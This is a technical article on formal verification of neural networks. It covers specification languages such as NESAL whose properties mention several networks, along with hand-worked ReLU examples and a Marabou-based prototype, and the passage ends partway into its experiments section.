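# Specification languages that let one property refer to several neural networks

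## What it means for a property to mention several networks

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. The field developed around statements about one network at a time, of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output lies in that one", and its tools and notations reflect that form. Some requirements do not fit it. "If a detector network sees a stop sign, the driving network brakes" mentions two networks, and "two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same answer" mentions one network twice. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, observed that the specification languages of existing verification tools, including the winners of the field's annual competition, could not express properties of several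 networks.

### Networks, verifiers and queries

A trained network is a function that takes a vector of numbers $x \in \mathbb{R}^m$, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another vector $f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^n$. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines this function as a composition of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function. The most important activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

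One of Bollig's examples has three ReLU neurons and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, so the expression equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$. With weights like 0.33 and 1.13 in the same structure, it is no longer obvious what the network computes, and this is normal for trained networks. A network that classifies inputs usually has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output, written $\arg\max f(x)$.

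Verifiers usually receive trained networks as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files. Each file describes a graph whose nodes are operations on arrays of numbers, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and whose edges carry the results from one operation to the next. The file does not specify what the network should do, so the property must be stated elsewhere and refer to the network.

A verifier is a tool that takes both and decides whether the property holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the standard problem with a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output:

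$$\forall x.\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

Their example comes from ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, in which a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. In the example, $P$ describes an intruder directly ahead and closing in, and $Q$ forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict".

No program can try infinitely many inputs one by one. But a "for all" statement is false exactly when it has an exception, so verifiers go looking for the exception:

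$$\exists x.\ P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x)).$$

This negated statement is the query. If some input makes it true, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample to the property. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. (The vocabulary takes some getting used to, because "unsatisfiable" is the good news.)

ReLU networks suit this kind of search because $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ has only two cases, both linear. Either $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$, or $z > 0$ and $y = z$. A verifier can therefore fix a case for every neuron and solve the resulting linear inequalities with a standard solver, but the number of combinations can double with every neuron. Other verifiers save work by computing a region that contains every possible output but may be larger than necessary. If that region lies only partly inside the safe zone, the method gives no verdict, as Abu Zaid, Neider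 and Yalçıner (2024) explain in *VeriFlow*.

### Local robustness: one network, one unknown input

Most verification research has concentrated on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given input $x^*$ leave the network's classification unchanged:

$$\forall x.\ \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(x^*).$$

Alberti and colleagues point out that it is appealing partly because it makes sense for images and text, where nobody can write down the correct output for every input.

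The formula contains $f$ twice, but it is effectively a property of one network application (one use of a network on one input). The image $x^*$ is known before verification starts, so anyone can run the network on it, read off the class $c$, and replace $\arg\max f(x^*)$ with $c$. Only the application to the unknown input remains. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the query consists of a box, $x^*_i - \varepsilon \le x_i \le x^*_i + \varepsilon$ for each $i$, and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as $c$.

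### Four ways to need more than one application

Robustness never has to say what an image shows. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a requirement that does: a car must slow down when a stop sign appears in its front camera. Spelling out "contains a stop sign" in pixels would mean capturing every position, shape and orientation a sign can have, and anyone who could do that would have no need of a trained network to find signs. So they train a second network $g$ to recognise stop signs, and use it in the "if" part of the property:

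$$\forall x.\ g(x) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Here $f$ is the network under verification and $g$ is a specification network, which represents a concept that is hard to define with a formula. NESAL is an assertion language designed for this purpose, with trained networks as predicates.

A proof of this formula constrains the controller only on inputs that $g$ classifies as stop signs. If $g$ misses a real sign, the "if" part is false and the formula allows any output from the controller. If $g$ classifies meaningless noise as a stop sign, a verifier can return that noise as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors.

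Specification networks can also cover many concepts at once. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. One of its conditions requires that an image containing the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears" be classified as a truck or a car. Checking this directly would require a verifier to reason about CLIP's large image encoder as well as the classifier. The paper avoids this by learning a simple affine map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's and checking the property on these representations.

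Comparing two networks on the same input gives a different kind of property. Engineers shrink networks to fit small devices, either by storing the numbers at lower precision (quantisation) or by cutting parts out (pruning), and they want the small network $f'$ to do what the original $f$ did. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, write the strict version as

$$\forall x \in X.\ |f(x) - f'(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

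Average accuracy cannot show whether a compressed network can replace the original, since the compressed network may still do much worse on particular inputs. For classifiers, Bollig gives a variant that requires only that the two networks output the same class, $\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f'(x)$. If this holds on the inputs that matter, the smaller network can safely replace the larger one.

Li and colleagues think the strict version is often too strict. A single exception violates it, so a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs fails just as one that deviates on 10% does. They instead certify that the bound holds on at least a chosen share of the inputs. The "for all" formulas considered here cannot express this requirement because it concerns the size of a set.

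Sometimes one network's output is the other's input:

$$\forall z \in Z.\ Q(f(g(z))).$$

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) needs properties that mention several networks to verify controllers that act on camera images, including one for emergency braking. No formula gives the camera's image, so a trained generative network $g(s, z)$ produces the image that the camera would take in state $s$ under conditions $z$, such as the lighting. The controller then acts on that image. This lets a verifier range over a few physical quantities instead of all possible arrays of pixels. Each action changes the state and therefore the next image, so unrolling the system for ten steps takes ten applications of each network. Any guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images are faithful.

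Abu Zaid and colleagues used the same arrangement to get better counterexamples. They checked whether a classifier of handwritten digits is confident whenever it answers 0 or 9, and an ordinary verifier found violations that were pure noise. When they put a generative model in front of the classifier and restricted that model to typical images, the counterexamples fell within the distribution of real digits.

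The remaining pattern applies one network to two unknown inputs. In credit scoring and insurance pricing, regulation can require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises, as Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. For a risk factor $x_i$, this is monotonicity:

$$\forall x, x'.\ \Big(x_i \le x'_i \wedge \bigwedge_{j \ne i} x_j = x'_j\Big) \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x').$$

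Fairness has nearly the same shape. Let $x_i$ be a sensitive feature such as gender, and require

$$\forall x, x'.\ \bigwedge_{j \ne i} x_j = x'_j \Rightarrow \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(x').$$

A counterexample to either is a pair of inputs. If two applicants differ only in gender but get different decisions, the pair violates fairness, even if neither decision looks wrong on its own. Counterexamples to global robustness are also pairs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define global robustness as the requirement that any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other give outputs within $\delta$. They distinguish it from local robustness by its having two unknown inputs instead of one.

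The second application doesn't make the problem much harder in the worst case. Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks, monotonicity, a form of fairness, and equivalence of two networks are all co-NP-complete, as is the ordinary one-network question about input and output ranges. (Roughly, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest cases.) Non-interference requires that secret inputs have no effect on the output. Wurm concludes that a tool that can compare two networks can decide it, once a front-end has duplicated the network and tied the public inputs together, but warns that "that front-end is real work". The classification doesn't cover typical running times, but it suggests that much of what kept users from working with these properties was notation and translation.

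### What a language has to provide

Bollig's "neural network logic" is a good measure of how little notation is needed. It starts from linear arithmetic over the real numbers, with sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, and adds a single new kind of statement:

$$N(x_1, \dots, x_m) = (y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

This is true when network $N$ maps the values of the $x$ variables to the values of the $y$ variables. The statement names the network and applies it, and because the inputs and outputs are ordinary variables, the rest of the formula can link them to anything else. The four patterns can each be written as two such statements plus a condition linking their variables.

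| Pattern | Applications | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Specification network in the "if" part | $g(x) = u$, $f(x) = y$ | Both read the same $x$ |
| Two networks compared | $f(x) = y$, $f'(x) = y'$ | Both read the same $x$; a constraint relates $y$ and $y'$ |
| One network fed by another | $g(z) = w$, $f(w) = y$ | The output $w$ of $g$ is the input of $f$ |
| One network, two inputs | $f(x) = y$, $f(x') = y'$ | Constraints relate $x$ to $x'$ and $y$ to $y'$ |

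Bollig proves that every formula of this logic over ReLU networks can be translated in polynomial time into plain linear arithmetic, by replacing each statement about a network with a formula that describes the network's neurons. Linear arithmetic is decidable, so these formulas are too, however many networks they name. Support for several networks came later in practical formats. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard text format for queries, assumes a single network with one input and one output, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*.

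### A detector and a controller

Two networks of one neuron each are enough to work through the stop-sign pattern by hand. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, as stand-ins for the pixels of an image. The detector and the controller are

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The detector fires when its output is 0.5 or more, and the controller brakes when its output is 0.5 or more. The property is that the controller brakes whenever the detector fires:

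$$\forall x_1, x_2 \in [0,1].\ g(x_1, x_2) \ge 0.5 \Rightarrow f(x_1, x_2) \ge 0.5.$$

Suppose the detector fires. Then $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0.5$, so $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, and since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ is at least 0.5. The controller's sum splits into pieces with known bounds:

$$2x_1 + x_2 - 1 = x_1 + (x_1 + x_2) - 1 \ge 0.5 + 1.5 - 1 = 1.$$

So $f$ is at least 1 whenever $g$ fires, which is twice the value braking requires, and the property holds. The minimum occurs only at $(0.5, 1)$, where both bounds are tight, with $g$ exactly 0.5 and $f$ exactly 1.

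A verifier would reach the same conclusion by querying for values in the box with $g(x_1, x_2) \ge 0.5$ and $f(x_1, x_2) < 0.5$. The detector's condition gives $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, as before. The controller's condition gives $2x_1 + x_2 < 1.5$, whether its ReLU's input is positive or negative. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives $x_1 < 0$, which the box rules out, so the query is unsatisfiable.

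The argument depends on both networks reading the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. If each network has its own copy of the inputs and the query doesn't require the copies to be equal, the query becomes satisfiable because the detector can fire on $(1, 1)$ while the controller outputs 0 on $(0, 0)$. This "counterexample" involves two different images, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the controller.

Suppose the braking threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.2 and everything else stays the same. At $(0.5, 1)$ the detector still fires, but the controller's output of 1 is now below the threshold, so the query is satisfiable and $(0.5, 1)$ is a counterexample. The violations fill a triangle with corners at $(0.5, 1)$, $(0.6, 1)$ and $(0.7, 0.8)$, which covers 1% of the input square, so a test on a single random input would miss them 99% of the time.

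## NESAL: an assertion language with trained networks as predicates

Xie and colleagues presented NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, at the IJCAI conference in 2022. A NESAL property has only three parts, in this order: a condition on the inputs, a list of network applications, and a condition on the inputs and outputs. Any network in the list can be a trained detector that stands for a concept. The layout comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 notation for proving programs correct, in which $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$ means that if $P$ is true before program $C$ runs, $Q$ is true afterwards. NESAL puts the list of network applications in place of the program.

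### The general form

Every NESAL property has the form

$$\{\varphi_{pre}\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow h_1(\vec{x}_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \vec{y}_n \leftarrow h_n(\vec{x}_n)\quad \{\varphi_{post}\}.$$

Each $h_i$ is the name of either the network under verification $f$ or one of the specification networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$. A name may occur more than once, so $n$ is the number of applications, not the number of networks. The vectors $\vec{x}_i$ and $\vec{y}_i$ are the input and output of the $i$-th application, and their lengths must match the network's input and output sizes. Xie and colleagues assume a single network under verification to keep the presentation simple, but say that their framework extends easily to several.

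The precondition $\varphi_{pre}$ may refer only to inputs, while the postcondition $\varphi_{post}$ may also refer to outputs. Both are quantifier-free formulas about real numbers that combine comparisons using "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

To define what a property means, write $\varphi_{assign}$ for the list in the middle and combine the three parts into one formula:

$$\psi := (\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_{assign}) \rightarrow \varphi_{post}.$$

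The property holds if $\psi$ is valid, meaning true for all values of all its variables. Although $\leftarrow$ looks like an assignment in a program, in $\psi$ it is just the equation $\vec{y}_i = h_i(\vec{x}_i)$. The order of the list therefore makes no difference. And since a network returns exactly one output for each input, the values of the $\vec{x}$ variables fix those of the $\vec{y}$ variables. (Any other values make $\varphi_{assign}$ false and $\psi$ trivially true.) So validity amounts to

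$$\forall \vec{x}_1, \cdots, \vec{x}_n.\ \varphi_{pre}(\vec{x}_1, \cdots, \vec{x}_n) \Rightarrow \varphi_{post}(\vec{x}_1, \cdots, \vec{x}_n, h_1(\vec{x}_1), \cdots, h_n(\vec{x}_n)).$$

As before, the query is the negation, here $\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_{assign} \wedge \neg\varphi_{post}$, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. (Anyone who looks up Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper will find "satisfiable" at this point. That is a misprint, as the theorem's own gloss, "$\psi$ is valid", makes clear.)

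Keeping outputs out of the precondition doesn't limit which properties can be expressed. "If $A$ and $B$, then $C$" is equivalent to "if $A$, then if $B$ then $C$", so a condition on an output can always go into an "if" inside the postcondition. By the same equivalence, an author could move the whole precondition there and write $\{true\}$ in its place. A separate precondition makes properties easier to read but doesn't add expressive power.

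### Properties written in NESAL

The stop-sign property becomes

$$\{\vec{x}_1 = \vec{x}_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}_1) \wedge y_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x}_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}.$$

The detector's answer is an output, so it appears in the postcondition. The precondition only requires that both networks receive the same image. If it were $\{true\}$ instead, the property would hold only when the detector never fired or the controller braked on every image.

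The variables stand for real numbers, so "yes" and "decelerate" are abbreviations. The controller in this example chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate". If it has one output per command, $y_1 = \text{decelerate}$ is short for three inequalities, which require the score for "decelerate" to be higher than each of the other scores.

The detector and controller with one neuron each, $g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, need no abbreviations. With $\vec{x} = (x_1, x_2)$ and $\vec{x}' = (x'_1, x'_2)$, the property is

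$$\{\vec{x} = \vec{x}' \wedge 0 \le x_1 \le 1 \wedge 0 \le x_2 \le 1\}\quad y \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge y' \leftarrow g(\vec{x}')\quad \{y' \ge 0.5 \rightarrow y \ge 0.5\}.$$

The query is a plain list of constraints:

- $x_1 = x'_1$ and $x_2 = x'_2$, with both values between 0 and 1
- $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x'_1 + x'_2 - 1)$
- $y' \ge 0.5$ and $y < 0.5$

These constraints led to the contradiction $x_1 < 0$ when solved by hand, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

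#### Restricting a property to familiar data

A specification network can also describe which inputs matter. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs a network will never receive in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the inputs it will receive. The common workaround is to draw a small region around every training input, of which there can be millions.

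Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder instead. This is a network trained to reproduce its own input, usually after compressing it. It tends to do this well on data like its training data and badly on anything else, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. If $P$ is the original property, $d$ a distance and $\varepsilon$ a threshold, the restricted property is

$$\{true\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge \vec{y}_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x})\quad \{d(\vec{x}, \vec{y}_2) \le \varepsilon \rightarrow P(\vec{x}, \vec{y}_1)\}.$$

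Here both applications use the same variable $\vec{x}$, which saves writing an equality in the precondition.

A lot depends on $\varepsilon$. When the controller with one neuron had to reach 1.2 instead of 0.5, the property failed on a small triangle of inputs. Suppose that the two pixels of a real image are always nearly equal. An autoencoder $r$ for such images could store only the mean of the two pixels and return it twice, so that its error on each pixel is $|x_1 - x_2|/2$. With $d$ as the largest error on any pixel, the restricted property has three networks:

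$$\{0 \le x_1 \le 1 \wedge 0 \le x_2 \le 1\}\quad y \leftarrow f(\vec{x}) \wedge y' \leftarrow g(\vec{x}) \wedge \vec{z} \leftarrow r(\vec{x})\quad \{(y' \ge 0.5 \wedge d(\vec{x}, \vec{z}) \le \varepsilon) \rightarrow y \ge 1.2\}.$$

A violation requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ and $2x_1 + x_2 < 2.2$. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives $x_1 < 0.7$, so $x_2 > 0.8$. The pixels then differ by more than 0.1, so the reconstruction error is more than 0.05. The property therefore holds for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but fails for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance at $(0.68, 0.83)$, where the detector's output is 0.51, the controller's is 1.19 and the reconstruction error is 0.075.

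So the same controller passes or fails depending on the $\varepsilon$ that the specification writer picked. Lowering $\varepsilon$ never makes the property harder to satisfy, and a low enough value may leave no inputs to check. Xie and colleagues say that counterexamples to the restricted property come from the data distribution "as captured by the autoencoder". But an autoencoder that copied every input perfectly, noise included, would restrict nothing, so a counterexample could then be noise.

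#### One network used twice

Local robustness around a fixed input $\vec{x}^*$ uses $f$ twice:

$$\{d(\vec{x}^*, \vec{x}) \le \varepsilon\}\quad y^* \leftarrow f(\vec{x}^*) \wedge y \leftarrow f(\vec{x})\quad \{y^* = y\}.$$

In this formula $f$ returns a class. If the network returned scores instead, the postcondition would have to compare the classes with the highest scores, since requiring identical scores would be too strict. The distance $d$ must also be expressible in the logic. "No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$" can be written as a list of linear inequalities. Straight-line distance involves squares, which NESAL permits but a verifier limited to linear constraints can't handle.

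If $\vec{x}^*$ becomes a variable, the formula covers all pairs of nearby inputs and expresses a global form of robustness. The postcondition $y^* = y$ then has to change, because any classifier that uses at least two classes has inputs arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of a class boundary, so every useful network would violate it. Global robustness therefore bounds the difference between the scores instead. Fairness also applies $f$ twice, with the equalities between features in the precondition.

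### Chains, rescaled inputs and "there exists"

The input of each application is a vector of variables, so $f(g(\vec{x}))$ is not a legal expression in NESAL. The equation that would connect the two networks, $\vec{x}_2 = \vec{y}_1$, can't go into the precondition either, because it mentions an output. But it can go into the "if" part of the postcondition:

$$\{\varphi(\vec{x}_1)\}\quad \vec{y}_1 \leftarrow g(\vec{x}_1) \wedge \vec{y}_2 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}_2)\quad \{\vec{x}_2 = \vec{y}_1 \rightarrow Q(\vec{y}_2)\}.$$

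This formula ranges over every possible $\vec{x}_2$. Where $\vec{x}_2$ differs from $g(\vec{x}_1)$, the "if" part is false and the formula requires nothing. Only the case $\vec{x}_2 = g(\vec{x}_1)$ is left, so the property is equivalent to

$$\forall \vec{x}_1.\ \varphi(\vec{x}_1) \Rightarrow Q(f(g(\vec{x}_1))).$$

The same technique covers specifications in which a generative network supplies the inputs. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines a "neural-symbolic specification" in which a generative model produces variations of a given image and the classifier must label all of them correctly. In NESAL, $g$ would be the generator and $f$ the classifier.

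Longer chains are possible but tedious to write. Unrolling the camera-based controller for ten steps would require an equation for each link between its twenty network applications, and whoever writes the specification must fix the number of steps in advance. Xie and colleagues give no example of a chain. In the extended version of their paper, they leave verification algorithms for "inter-depending" networks to future work.

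Transformations of an input need equations too. Suppose the controller takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the detector takes values from 0 to 255. NESAL has no way to write $g(255\,\vec{x})$, so the author has to replace the precondition $\{\vec{x}_1 = \vec{x}_2\}$ with $\{\vec{x}_2 = 255\,\vec{x}_1\}$. If the detector also works at half the resolution, each of its pixels is 255 times the average of four controller pixels, and the author has to write an equation for each detector pixel. A mistake in any equation produces a different property, and a verifier will check that property without detecting the mistake.

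NESAL also requires the author of a property to convert quantities to the network's units by hand. Every variable in a NESAL property is the input or output of some network application, so the general form does not allow a separate user variable, such as a distance in metres. If a network takes a distance of $p$ metres in the scaled form $(p - 100)/100$, the author must write a limit of 50 metres as $-0.5$. Vehicle, a later language, does this conversion automatically.

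Some properties don't fit at all. Every variable in a NESAL formula has an implicit "for all" in front of it, and the language offers no other quantifier. A bank might want to guarantee that every applicant whom its network refuses could make some small change that would get them accepted:

$$\forall \vec{x}.\ f(\vec{x}) = \text{refuse} \Rightarrow \exists \vec{x}'.\ d(\vec{x}, \vec{x}') \le \varepsilon \wedge f(\vec{x}') = \text{accept}.$$

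In NESAL, $\vec{x}'$ would also be universally quantified, so the property would no longer require that a suitable change exist. Negating the formula doesn't produce an ordinary query either, because a counterexample would be a refused applicant for whom every small change also leads to refusal, and no single choice of values for the variables can show that. Bollig's neural network logic has both universal and existential quantifiers and can state the property directly.

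One partial way around this limitation is to train another network $s$ to produce a changed input $s(\vec{x})$ for each applicant $\vec{x}$, and then use a chain in NESAL to prove that $s(\vec{x})$ is always close to $\vec{x}$ and always leads to acceptance. This would prove the original property, because $s(\vec{x})$ is the required $\vec{x}'$ for every $\vec{x}$. If the proof failed, the property might still hold, because there might be a better change than the one $s$ produces.

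### A proof is only as good as the specification network

A proof of the stop-sign property establishes a relation between two networks, so its implications for stop signs depend on how well the detector recognises them. If the detector never reports a stop sign, the property holds trivially, and Xie and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in some of their experiments.

They answer this objection by describing three sources of specification networks. First, developers can train a specification network themselves, following the advice about separate data and a different architecture. Suppose a controller ignores the 2% of stop signs that are partly covered by snow. A detector trained on the same images may miss exactly the same signs. The "if" part of the property is then false wherever the controller fails, so the verifier proves the property despite the failures. A detector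 trained on other data will probably recognise at least some of the snowy signs, and each of those is a counterexample the verifier can find.

Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers and interested companies could also share specification networks in public repositories, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as researchers already do with standard datasets. They put their own networks on GitHub. Regulators could also supply reference networks, or leave this to notified bodies such as Germany's TÜV, which test and certify products. A manufacturer would then have to prove its controller correct relative to the official detector, which would at least prevent it from choosing a detector that makes the proof easy.

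These proposals are sensible, but none of them shows that the detector is right. They make its errors less likely to coincide with the controller's, make them easier for others to notice, or make someone else responsible for them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a similar position on specifications that use generative networks. Such a specification is only as good as the network's model of real-world variation, and mismatches between specification and reality are common and often unavoidable in formal verification. The paper proposes that people review both the variations the network generates and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

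Mangal and colleagues build the dependence into their definitions. Their language, Con_spec, has a predicate for "concept $a$ is more strongly present in the image than concept $b$", and a separate function $rep$ measures how strongly each concept is present. A classifier satisfies a specification only with respect to a particular $rep$ and a particular set of inputs. Any function of the right type can serve as $rep$, including a neural network for each concept. With CLIP, captions that mention a concept are enough to define it, so nobody has to label images or train a detector for each new concept. Mangal and colleagues also test statistically whether the resulting measurements agree with human-understandable concepts. A proof in NESAL needs the same kind of evidence, but NESAL has no place to record it.

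The objection doesn't apply to networks built by hand. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses properties such as monotonicity, fairness and global robustness with auxiliary networks that capture the constraints exactly. One auxiliary network generates the inputs to compare, and another checks the outputs. For example, a network can compute $|a - b|$ exactly for all $a$ and $b$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, without any training. NESAL could use networks like these too, but only for conditions that someone can write as a formula, which rules out conditions like "contains a stop sign".

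### An earlier version of the idea

Xie and colleagues describe their framework as, to the best of their knowledge, the first neuro-symbolic approach to formal verification. Its central idea, using a trained network as the "if" part of a property, is older. Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied it in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (DATE 2020) to an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". Nobody can define a bend in terms of pixels, so they used a trained network for that condition.

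They trained what they called an input property characterizer, a small classifier that outputs 1 if the road bends to the right and 0 otherwise. Unlike a NESAL specification network, it doesn't read the image. It reads the values of neurons in one of the last layers of the network under verification. The two networks therefore share all the earlier layers, and a verifier can ignore those layers and start from the shared neurons. If $t$ stands for the remaining layers, $h$ for the characterizer, $\vec{n}$ for the values of the shared neurons and $R$ for the dangerous outputs, the check in NESAL notation would be

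$$\{\vec{n} \in S\}\quad \vec{y} \leftarrow t(\vec{n}) \wedge c \leftarrow h(\vec{n})\quad \{c = 1 \rightarrow \neg R(\vec{y})\}.$$

The set $S$ limits the neuron values that the verifier has to consider. If $S$ contains every value that any image could produce, the proof covers all images, but $S$ may be too large for a proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training images. When these ranges proved too loose, they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. A proof based on such a set holds only for values inside it, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever a value falls outside. The set serves a similar purpose to the autoencoder condition in NESAL and was introduced for a similar reason, because starting from all possible pixel values always gave counterexamples so far from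 real images that experts rejected them.

Verifying only the last few layers is a great advantage for a car that processes images with millions of pixels. But this design rules out the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend, since the characterizer can't detect anything that the earlier layers of the network under verification have discarded. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train a characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes, which did little better than chance. They suggest that a network that only has to output a waypoint drops unrelated information before its last layers.

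Using data from one segment of the German A9 motorway, they conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead in that situation, and they suspect the network itself is the cause.

They were also more explicit than Xie and colleagues about how mistakes by the trained condition weaken a proof. Their basic method assumes that the characterizer is correct on every input. Without that assumption, the guarantee holds only with probability $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an input has the property in question but the characterizer outputs 0. The proof doesn't cover those inputs. The guarantee also requires the network to behave safely on any training images that the characterizer misses. False alarms don't weaken the guarantee, because they only add to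 the inputs that the proof covers.

The same reasoning applies to NESAL, but a small $\gamma$ can be misleading because it is a share of all inputs. If 1% of images show a stop sign and the detector misses a tenth of those, $\gamma$ is 0.1%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99.9%, even though the proof covers only nine in ten stop signs. For a safety case, the miss rate among actual stop signs is more useful.

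### NESAL since 2022

Later work has adopted NESAL's idea more than its notation. Neider, one of NESAL's designers, also co-authored VeriFlow, which uses a generative model in place of NESAL's autoencoder. He also co-authored *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda on vehicles, drones and other physical systems that contain large AI models. The agenda cites NESAL's approach as one way to state properties that connect a network's outputs to the symbolic representations that other components use, such as a scene graph, which lists the objects around a vehicle and their relations. It does not add to the language itself.

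Xie and colleagues built a NESAL prototype, NSV, by extending the verifier Marabou. In their 2025 overview, which concentrates on CAISAR and Vehicle, Cordeiro and colleagues mention NESAL only in passing and say, not quite correctly, that it "has no implementation".

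## The NESAL prototype: extending Marabou and testing 2,200 cases

Xie and colleagues wrote NSV (Neuro-Symbolic Verifier), a Python program, to show that an existing verifier could check NESAL properties. NSV is built on Marabou, a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases. It reached a verdict in all but one of 2,200 test cases, but only 50 of those verdicts were proofs, and Xie and colleagues believe those proofs were empty.

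### From a property to one set of constraints

The translation replaces each network in a property with constraints on its neurons. Every neuron $v$ gets a variable $X_v$ for its output. A ReLU neuron also gets a variable $Y_v$ for the sum that goes into the ReLU, and the constraint

$$Y_v = b_v + \sum_{v'} w_{v'v} X_{v'} \ \wedge\ (Y_v \le 0 \rightarrow X_v = 0)\ \wedge\ (Y_v > 0 \rightarrow X_v = Y_v).$$

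The sum runs over the neurons $v'$ that feed into $v$, with weights $w_{v'v}$, and $b_v$ is the bias. For the one-neuron controller $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the first part is $Y = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$. At the input $(0.5, 1)$, only $Y = 1$ and $X = 1$ satisfy the whole constraint.

The formula $\varphi_f$ joins the constraints of all neurons in $f$ with "and". Once the inputs have values, the constraints determine the values in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the outputs. An assignment therefore satisfies $\varphi_f$ exactly when its values are those the network computes on some input.

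Each specification network contributes a formula of the same kind with its own neuron variables. The query is

$$\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_{g_1} \wedge \cdots \wedge \varphi_{g_k} \wedge \neg\varphi_{post}.$$

The correctness theorem confirms that, as before, the property holds if and only if the query is unsatisfiable.

One formula per network is enough when a property applies each network once. Fairness applies $f$ to two applicants, and the same neuron can have different values for each, so the fairness property needs two copies of $\varphi_f$ with separate variables.

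The negation affects only the postcondition, so the query never contains a negated ReLU constraint. Specialised solvers such as Marabou can handle "$X$ is the ReLU of $Y$" but not its negation, so they can take these queries, as can general-purpose solvers such as Z3. The logic does not depend on how many networks the constraints came from or which of them are specification networks.

### Three changes to Marabou

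At the time, Marabou accepted only one network per query. (It now reads an ONNX file together with a VNN-LIB file, or a query built in Python, as the 2026 *Marabou Tutorial* explains.) Xie and colleagues made three changes:

- They extended the input language to accept several networks and properties written in NESAL.
- They added bookkeeping that records which variables and constraints belong to which network.
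- They extended the reporting of counterexamples, so that one counterexample can contain inputs to several networks or relate the networks to each other.

None of this required substantial changes to Marabou's core. The solver still receives one list of variables and constraints, and the bookkeeping makes it possible to translate the solver's answer back into a statement about, for example, a detector and a controller.

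### Three properties on two sets of images

The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the first ten of the 43 classes in GTSRB, a German dataset of traffic signs. Xie and colleagues tested three properties, each with the precondition $\{true\}$ and the same input image $\vec{x}$ for both networks.

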